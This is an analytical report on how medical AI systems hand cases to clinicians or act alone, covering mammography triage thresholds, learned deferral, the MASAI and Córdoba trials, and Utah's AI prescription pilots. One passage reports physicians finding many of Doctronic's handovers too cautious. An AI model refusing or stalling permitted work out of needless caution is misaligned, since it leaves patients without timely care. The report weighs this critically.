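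Clearing an exam can't reveal a cancer that the radiologist missed, so the whole gain in sensitivity came from the upper threshold. Leibig and colleagues intended the AI to warn a radiologist who had judged one of these exams normal, and she would then decide whether to recall the woman. The simulation assumed that she always accepted the warning, which the experiments on algorithm aversion give reason to doubt. It also left out interval cancers, so "sensitivity" here is measured only against cancers that double reading had found. Vara, which developed the AI, paid for the study.

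An upper threshold can also identify patients who should get a better test. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues, who simulated leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms unread. Women with very high scores whom two radiologists had cleared would get further imaging, such as an MRI scan, which could reveal cancers that both radiologists had missed.

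### What should the clearing threshold be?

A hospital can derive the threshold by weighting each type of mistake and each clinician's read by how undesirable it is. Suppose a missed case of disease has a weight of 100, a needless recall 1 and a clinician's read 0.05. Only the ratios between the weights matter. Suppose also that the clinician misses 10% of disease cases and recalls 3% of healthy people.

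If the AI clears someone whose probability of disease is p, the expected cost is 100p. If the clinician reads the image instead, the hospital pays 0.05 for her time. It also pays 10p on average for the disease she misses and 0.03(1 − p) for the healthy people she recalls. The AI should therefore clear the case alone when

100p < 0.05 + 10p + 0.03(1 − p).

Collecting the terms gives 90.03p < 0.08, so p must be below about 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

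The upper threshold follows in the same way. If the AI recalls everyone with risk p, and further tests always find the disease, the only cost comes from recalling healthy people and averages 1 − p per person. This is less than the cost of having the clinician read the image when p is above about 0.084. With these costs, the clinician should read the images of everyone whose risk is between about 0.09% and 8.4%.

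The sorting depends most on the weight given to a missed disease. If that weight is 1,000 instead of 100, the clearing threshold falls to about 0.00009, and the AI will clear very few cases. The clinician's time matters less. Even if her time were given no weight, the AI should clear cases with a risk below about 0.0003, because at that level her needless recalls do more harm than her rare detections do good. The same kind of calculation could decide when software may renew a prescription without a doctor, though the weights would be different.

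The threshold applies to each case, so a hospital that checks only the average risk of the cleared group will clear too many cases. An early simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), used an AI that scored exams from 1 to 10. Clearing exams with scores of 1 and 2 removed 17% of the reading work and 1% of the exams with cancer. Clearing all exams with scores up to 5 removed 47% of the work and 7% of the exams with cancer.

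Suppose the same shares held in a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women. Raising the cut-off for clearing exams from 2 to 5 would leave another 300 exams unread, containing 0.36 cancers on average, a risk of 0.0012 each. On the costs above, a clinician should read at least some of those 300. The average risk across all 470 exams with scores up to 5 seems just acceptable, at about 0.0009 each (0.42 cancers in total), but the very safe exams with scores of 1 and 2 lower that average.

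### When the AI's probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that the AI is well calibrated, meaning that p matches how often patients actually have the disease. For example, among patients to whom the AI gives a probability of 0.1%, about 1 in 1,000 should have it.

Suppose the AI gives each of 100,000 people a probability of 0.0005, well below the threshold. If that probability is correct, 50 of them have the disease. Clearing them all costs 5,000, while having the clinician read their images would cost about 8,500, so the rule saves about 3,500. If the AI instead understates the risk fourfold, 200 of them have the disease. Clearing them all then misses all 200 and costs 20,000, while having the clinician read their images would miss 20 and cost about 10,000.

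The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of a diagnostic AI, would not reveal this mistake. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a random sick person a higher score than a random healthy one. Dividing every probability by four would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would not change. Something similar happened in the German study when Leibig and colleagues ran the AI by itself. They set its single threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 86% on one set of data. At the two new sites, the AUC was slightly higher than on the first set (0.951 against 0.943), but at that threshold the AI found 84.6% of the cancers, 2.6 percentage points fewer than the local radiologists.

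Checking calibration near the clearing threshold is slow because so few people there have the disease. Among 10,000 cleared people with a true risk of 0.0009, we would expect 9 cases, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 15. A hospital would need tens of thousands of cleared patients to tell a safe rule from one that misses twice as much disease. In cancer screening, it would also have to wait a year or more for the missed cancers to appear.

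### Predicting who will be right

A rule based on p accounts for the AI's confidence but treats the clinician as equally good on every case. When both do poorly on the same images, deferral takes up the clinician's time without improving the answer. Learned deferral is meant to avoid this by training a second model to predict whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about each case.

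The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. In the preprint, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, explain how it works:

1. The hospital collects past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the truth, for instance from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't need the images or access to the inside of the diagnostic AI.
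2. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician was right about sick people and about healthy people. The AI's answer at that score is already known.
3. The hospital chooses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which says how much it values sensitivity relative to specificity.
4. When a new case arrives, CoDoC defers to the clinician if her advantage at that score, weighted in this way, is positive. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

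Suppose the AI would clear a band of low scores that contains 2% of all people with cancer and 30% of all healthy people. In this band, the clinician has caught half of the cancers and recalled 3% of the healthy people. Deferring the band to her would raise overall sensitivity by 1 percentage point and lower specificity by 0.9 points. If λ is 0.5, the gain outweighs the loss and she reads these cases, but if λ is 0.4, the AI clears them.

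CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because the number of sick patients is usually small. Without smoothing, many different thresholds can fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new cases. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used. The two performed almost identically on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

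The resulting rule often resembles the familiar one with two thresholds. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), the AI decides alone at very low and very high scores, and the clinician decides in between. CoDoC places the thresholds where the clinician becomes better than the AI.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading with arbitration had found 67.6% of these cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. With CoDoC deferring to that process when necessary, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and the number of human reads fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. At another setting, the combination found 71.0% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 95.1% of the healthy women. That loss was within the preprint's non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points,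 but it means about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than double reading.

Tests of CoDoC also showed that deferral does not improve every AI system. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial systems that examine chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using past cases from Dhaka. For three of the systems, it raised specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It gave no improvement for the two best systems, and almost none even when the researchers trained it on the test cases and their answers and allowed up to ten separate score ranges in which to defer. The radiologists may still have been right about some patients whom these two systems got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those patients from the AI's scores. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

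Outside these two fields, the amount of labour that deferral saves varies between studies. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at early scarring, so choosing between them reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022), an AI looked for other illnesses in patients' records. Learned deferral raised its F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive findings that are correct) from 0.70 to 0.82 on the patients it kept, but it had to hand about half of all patients to a clinician.

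CoDoC itself remained a simulation. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical": it used historical data, and no clinician worked with the system.

### Deferring with advice

CoDoC defers to a clinician who works without the AI. But clinicians who see the AI's advice sometimes do better and sometimes worse, as the experiments in the previous section showed, so a hospital might want to show the advice only when it helps. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) add this option. Their second model chooses between the AI alone, a clinician without the AI's advice and a clinician with it. They suggest it could be useful at night, when the available doctor may not have the right specialty.

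To train such a model, a hospital needs to know how clinicians perform on the same images with and without the AI. The main dataset, Collab-CXR, has this information for 324 chest X-rays, on which radiologists judged whether findings such as a fracture or an enlarged heart were present. The other two datasets are larger but have no readings by radiologists using AI, so Sun and colleagues simulated those readings and the AI's answers. The table gives accuracy across all the findings.

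| Dataset | Best of AI alone, clinician alone and clinician with advice | Deferral without advice | Deferral with advice as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the model deferred 38% of the decisions. Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone on this dataset. Sun and colleagues think this is because the dataset was too small to learn a useful rule from.

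The improvement is surprisingly large given that the three arrangements were within half a percentage point of one another on Collab-CXR. The reason seems to be that each was good at different findings. One version of the model reached 97.5% when given only the name of the finding, without the X-ray or the AI's output. That version must treat every possible fracture the same way, so it is in effect a list of who should look for fractures, who should look for enlarged hearts and so on. Adding information from the image did not improve the model and sometimes made it worse. The result is useful to hospitals because they could write such a list without any machine learning. It is much weaker evidence that a model can identify, patient by patient, when a clinician needs advice.

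Another reason for caution is that Sun and colleagues pooled their radiologists' opinions into one average reader, because different radiologists had read different X-rays. That average reader may be steadier than the single radiologist on duty at night. Accuracy also weights a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm equally. CoDoC had learned from recorded clinical decisions four years before Sun and colleagues' study, which they describe as the first of learned deferral to use real readers' opinions of medical images.

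### MASAI: one reader or two

The simulations suggest that sorting should work. The strongest test in practice is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The software, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier study by Balta and colleagues, in which a similar rule assigned one reader to exams that scored 1 to 7. This cut the work by about a third without missing any cancers that screening had found.

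Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and left 19 out of the analysis.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
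| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the interval cancers as 82 against 93 and the reduction in reading work as 44%.

Interval cancers were the main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of standard screening. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the test. But the interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so headlines that reported fewer interval cancers as an established benefit overstated the result.

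The increase in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. The AI group therefore had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

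Some of the extra cancers would have grown and turned up at the next screen, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have harmed the woman. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, slow-growing cancers that never cause harm could also fit that description. Encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers report these numbers only as descriptions. The next round of screening should help settle the matter, because fewer cancers in the AI group would mean that the first round found some of them early.

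In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image. Gommers stressed this in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, and said the study did not support replacing health professionals with AI. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist was necessary. A 44% reduction in reading implies that about 88% of the exams had one reader, and a rule of this kind can save at most half of the reading.

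The radiologists in the AI group also had the software's marks to help them, so the trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the assistance. A hospital that adopted only the sorting could not expect the same results.

### Córdoba: leaving low-risk exams unread

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, went further in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but under the AI strategy no human read exams that scored 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The group had already simulated such a rule on nearly 16,000 past exams, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that it could have left more than 70% of them unread by radiologists without losing sensitivity.

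The new trial included 31,301 women, and the researchers applied both strategies to every exam. Two radiologists therefore also read each mammogram in the ordinary way, so no woman went without a human reading. This design made the comparison precise and protected the participants, but it meant that the trial, unlike MASAI, could not measure interval cancers separately for each strategy.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results. The AI strategy left 19,917 exams unread and cut the reading work by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, against 198 with standard double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of the women instead of 4.8%. The researchers had set a limit of a 5% relative increase in recalls, and the actual increase was 14.8%, so the strategy failed this part of its test. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more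 breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, which the figures don't support.)

All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found, and all its recalls, were in the third of exams that radiologists read with the software's help, since no cancer could be detected in an unread exam. Leaving the other two-thirds unread did not itself improve detection, and it missed 11 cancers that standard double reading found. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) contrasts these 11 with the 54 that radiologists missed without its software. That comparison is too generous to the AI strategy, which missed another 13 cancers in exams that radiologists did read, or 24 in all.

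On the costs used earlier, the 11 missed cancers come to 1,100. Standard double reading of the 19,917 exams takes 39,834 reads, which cost about 1,990, and also leads to some needless recalls. The exclusion was therefore worth it on those costs, but if a missed cancer cost twice as much, the saving in reading time alone would no longer cover the missed cancers.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from many X-rays, and the other two were in women who had ordinary digital mammograms. Based on the workload figures, the AI cleared roughly 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 digital ones, so it missed about 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 digital ones. The missed cancers cost about 900 in the tomosynthesis group, almost as much as the reading time saved, and about 200 in the digital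 group. Eleven cancers are too few for firm conclusions, and radiologists may find more cancers with the better images. Still, the difference suggests that the same score can mean a different risk on a different machine, and that a hospital with both machines may need two thresholds.

Transpara's scores are not probabilities. About 64% of the exams in Córdoba scored 1 to 7, and about 88% of those in MASAI scored 1 to 9, roughly as expected if each score covered a tenth of all exams. Before a hospital can apply the cost calculation, it has to use its own follow-up data to work out how common cancer is at each score.

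ScreenPoint also states that American and European regulators have not approved Transpara for leaving exams unread by a person. Programmes that want to save labour but still have a person read every image can follow MASAI or replace one of the two readers with the AI.

### Sorted piles and changing patients

Sorting changes the mix of cases the clinician reads. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a later study from the German programme, notes that radiologists there read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. The decisions that Leibig and colleagues reused were made under these conditions. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI couldn't settle might concentrate better because fewer of them are routine, but she might also tire faster or become too ready to recall women.

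Leibig and colleagues point out that their rule removes exams the AI confidently labels as cancer as well as those it confidently labels as normal, which leaves the proportion of cancers in the referred pile close to that of the whole population. The Córdoba rule removed only exams with low scores. Among the exams that its radiologists read, about 21 per 1,000 had a known cancer, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all the women. Under the AI strategy, the radiologists recalled about 15% of the women in this pile, and all of the roughly 220 additional recalls came from it. They may have been more suspicious because they knew the software had rated all these exams as higher risk, or because of the software's marks, but the trial's design can't separate these two effects.

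The cost calculation also assumed that the clinician misses 10% of disease at every level of risk, but cancers with low scores are probably harder to see. According to ScreenPoint, 10 of the 11 cancers that the AI wrongly cleared (91%) had been found by only one of the two radiologists. Radiologists therefore missed the cancer in 10 of 22 readings, or 45%. Using 45% instead of 10% raises the clearing threshold from 0.0009 to about 0.0015. A clinician who would often miss these cancers adds less by reading the exams, so leaving the exams to the AI is more reasonable than the original calculation suggested.

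Software updates can also change how cases are sorted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in both trials, 1.7, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would therefore fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. This is an improvement, but it means neither trial tested the sorting that a hospital with the newer version would get. For interval cancers, the share with the top score hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%).

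A change in the patients can make an AI's probabilities wrong even if the software stays the same. Suppose that an AI gives well-calibrated probabilities in a population where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a programme then uses it in one where 12 in 1,000 do. If the images of women with and without cancer look the same in both populations, a score that corresponded to a risk of 0.0009 in the first corresponds to about 0.0018 in the second, twice the clearing threshold. Such changes are likely, because recent guidelines recommend extending mammography screening to women in their forties and early seventies, whose risks differ from those of the women screened until now.

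Retraining the sorting rule on local cases can help when an AI is less accurate at a new site. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography AI from Britain to an American screening centre, its accuracy fell. They then trained CoDoC, their sorting rule, on cases from that centre. The combination of AI and local radiologists outperformed either alone and more than halved the number of human reads. But retraining requires clinicians' opinions on a full range of cases, and a hospital no longer collects these once its clinicians stop reading low-risk exams.

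The hospital could have a radiologist read a random sample of the cleared exams. At the rate seen in Córdoba, though, a sample of 1,000 would contain on average about 0.5 cancers that double reading could find, so it would give almost no warning that the AI had started to miss more. The share of exams that the AI clears is much quicker to track. If that share jumped from 64% to 75% after a software update or a change of mammography machine, the hospital could return to reading every exam while it found out why, without waiting two years for the interval cancers.

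## Which tasks are being given to AI alone, and on what conditions?

In the screening trials, a radiologist still read every mammogram. When an AI works alone, a pharmacist may dispense a drug before any clinician has looked at the case, though a clinician may check the decision afterwards. The authorities that allow this generally limit which patients, drugs or images the system may handle, and list when it must hand a case to a clinician. Utah has published detailed terms of this kind for prescriptions.

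### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules to test a technology. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

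The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
2. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a more recent one with a different dose or schedule, it hands the case to a physician.
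3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a physician.

The software must also hand over cases that are complicated or contain conflicting information, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

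Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 permitted drugs, none of them injectable. The original list included drugs that need careful monitoring, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause bleeding, and mistakenly refusing to renew one can lead to a stroke, so referring every doubtful case to a physician is safe only if the physician responds quickly.

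The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard.)

The AI therefore works alone only from the second phase, which Doctronic had not reached by October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that month that a physician still had to approve each renewal. The agreement's first twelve months were also due to end that month, with one possible extension of up to a year. Physicians and the AI have so far shared the work in the pilot, although *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin,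 2026) described an AI that renews prescriptions "without a doctor".

### What does 91% agreement show?

Utah has published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and 69% of the handovers. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to roughly the following:

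| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information first |
| Hand over (280) | 193 | 87, thought the AI too cautious |

These figures suggest that the AI can tell routine requests from doubtful ones. If "too cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians favoured renewal in 91% of the cases where the AI proposed it and only 31% of those it handed over. Software that renewed every prescription would have agreed with the physicians in about 74% of cases.

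These figures don't show whether the AI or the physician was right about the other 9% of proposed renewals. A physician who wanted more information might have noticed an overdue kidney test or asked for a test the patient did not need. Doctronic had a second physician review these cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of the proposed renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

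The 97% overstates agreement because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Out of 100 proposed renewals, the first physician questioned 9, and the second sided with the AI on 6 of them. Suppose the second physician had read all 100 and also questioned 9, made up of the 3 that both physicians questioned and 6 of the 91 that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 of the 100. The company could report 85%, 91% or 97% agreement from the same opinions, depending on how it counted them.

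A better comparison is how often physicians agree with each other, since it would be unreasonable to expect them to agree with the AI more often than that. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another.

An agreement rate also can't be used to detect errors that the AI and the physicians share. These are a particular risk here because the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on a blood thinner about bleeding, the physician reading its summary wouldn't know about any bleeding either. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and automation bias may have made them more likely to approve what the AI proposed. To find shared errors, someone has to gather the history independently or follow up the patients.

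Utah has begun to address some of this. It has started an independent evaluation. Officials have also considered whether Doctronic should be required to have access to the health record kept by the patient's usual provider (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the software had found possible weaknesses, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The officials did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

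### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI chooses a patient's first prescription. Patients photograph their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The software then scores the acne and selects a cream or gel. HealthDay (2026) reports that it can choose from eight topical medicines. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the pilot's length at twelve months from launch and states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

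Utah's pilot lets AI prescribe acne treatments only to adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the reasons for exclusion. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that the AI refers the patient to a physician if it is not confident enough to recommend a treatment. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says a clinician also takes over when the treatment isn't working or the patient needs something other than a cream or gel.

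Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla's agreement allows less physician review only if the AI agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug. The Utah Department of Commerce describes stricter requirements for Legion Health, another company whose AI renews prescriptions.

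| Pilot | Physician checks before the prescription goes out | Physician checks all prescriptions afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | first 250 patients | next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | no figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | first 250 requests | next 1,000 requests | random monthly sample | over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | first 100 patients | next 400 patients | at least 10% a month | at least 95% |

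Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both Nolla's and Legion's pass marks, and its 97% would meet only Nolla's. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on whether it counts the second physician's opinion, so an agreement of this kind needs to define how to calculate the rate as well as the pass mark.

Nolla's test is less demanding than it sounds because it covers few cases. If the true agreement rate were 93%, the AI would still agree with doctors in at least 95 of the first 100 cases about 29% of the time. The rule on hard stops is weaker still. If 5 of the first 100 patients should not have the drug, an AI that misses 45% of such patients would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Nolla could test this better with several hundred made-up patients who each have a reason for exclusion. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that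 the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of the company's internal tests, but that figure has the same limits as Doctronic's.

Reports from early November 2026 give no sign that Nolla has left its first stage, in which two physicians review every prescription in advance. For the next stage, HealthDay describes weekly reviews and KDXU describes daily ones. A week's delay in review would usually mean some extra redness or peeling with an acne cream but could be fatal with flecainide, so the timing of later checks should depend on how quickly the drug can do harm.

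### How many harm-free cases are enough?

Suppose an AI has handled n cases in a row without harming anyone. If the true chance of harm in each case is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest harm rate that would still produce this run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the pilots, counting each patient as one case.

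| Harm-free cases in a row | Upper limit on the harm rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 1 in 33 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1 in 83 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

So even if none of Doctronic's 1,250 closely reviewed patients were harmed, the AI might still seriously harm 1 patient in 500. If one patient were harmed, the company would need about 4,700 cases with no second harm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate of serious harm is below 1 in 1,000.

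The rule also assumes that someone notices every harm, that future patients resemble past ones and that the software stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its handovers too cautious. That could reduce delays for some patients, but the tuned system would renew prescriptions that the old one had handed over, so a record without harms under the old settings would be little evidence that the new system is safe for these patients. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, however, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

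In the first phase, physicians can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. To judge the AI alone, the company has to count the renewals that would have caused harm if nobody had stopped them.

Monthly sampling may miss rare errors too. Suppose Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 1,000 was dangerous. A random 5% sample would contain 500 renewals and would miss every dangerous one in about 61% of months. Random sampling can detect common faults, but to find rare ones the company would do better to check the riskiest drugs more often and look for patients who later needed hospital care.

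### The medical board's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its medical objection was that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

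The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the AI had to ask about most of the things the board had listed. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also offered to share the pilot's data and consult the board on future proposals.

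Physician review is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when the AI will renew prescriptions before anyone reviews them. The state relies there on evidence from the first phase, and agreement rates are weak evidence about missed side effects.

The board's case also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful physician. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a structured set of questions might be more thorough than what many patients get now. Without the AI, some patients would also have run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also opposes treating renewals as low-risk and stresses that they can require individual judgement, such as recognising that a patient's condition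 has changed. The pilot can't settle the disagreement, because it has no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way. The state could create one by randomly assigning willing patients to Doctronic or to an ordinary clinic and following both groups.

Zach Boyd, who directs the policy office, told Fierce Healthcare that the state and the board have since set up a joint working group. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, that Nolla met the board before its launch, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. That makes the review less dependent on people the company pays. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state's expanded programme includes third-party evaluators.

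### Eye and skin screening

Diagnosis has older examples of AI working alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes. Family practices that use it refer patients to an eye doctor if it detects more than mild disease or if their photographs remain too poor to assess.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018) reports the main trial of the software. It was led by Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software. Among 819 people at ten American primary care sites, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer about 84 people who did not have it.

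This is stronger evidence than an agreement rate. Specialists at an independent centre determined who had the disease from more detailed images, so the trial could count errors that a doctor might also have made from the software's photographs. The software's mistakes are also less harmful than prescribing mistakes, because it only decides who needs an eye examination, and retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for the next screen to catch a missed case. The FDA has since cleared other systems for the same task, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. According to Holland & Knight, Medicare proposed in July 2026 to move AI for diabetic retinopathy to a new payment category for software in 2027.

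The British system DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions in patients whom family doctors have urgently referred for suspected cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies it as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. In 2025 DERM received European certification for use without a clinician's review. That year NICE, which advises the English health service, recommended using it for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin.

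Skin Analytics has reported that DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out melanoma, against 98.9% for dermatologists. But most all-clears are right when a disease is uncommon, so the important figure is the share of melanomas that DERM wrongly clears. That share is hard to measure because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless. Doctors may discover a missed melanoma only when the patient returns with a larger one, so hospitals need to follow up the patients whom DERM has cleared. In 2024 the US FDA authorised a skin device called DermaSensor, but only to help a doctor decide whom to refer, so the doctor and the device share the task.

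### Licensing an AI

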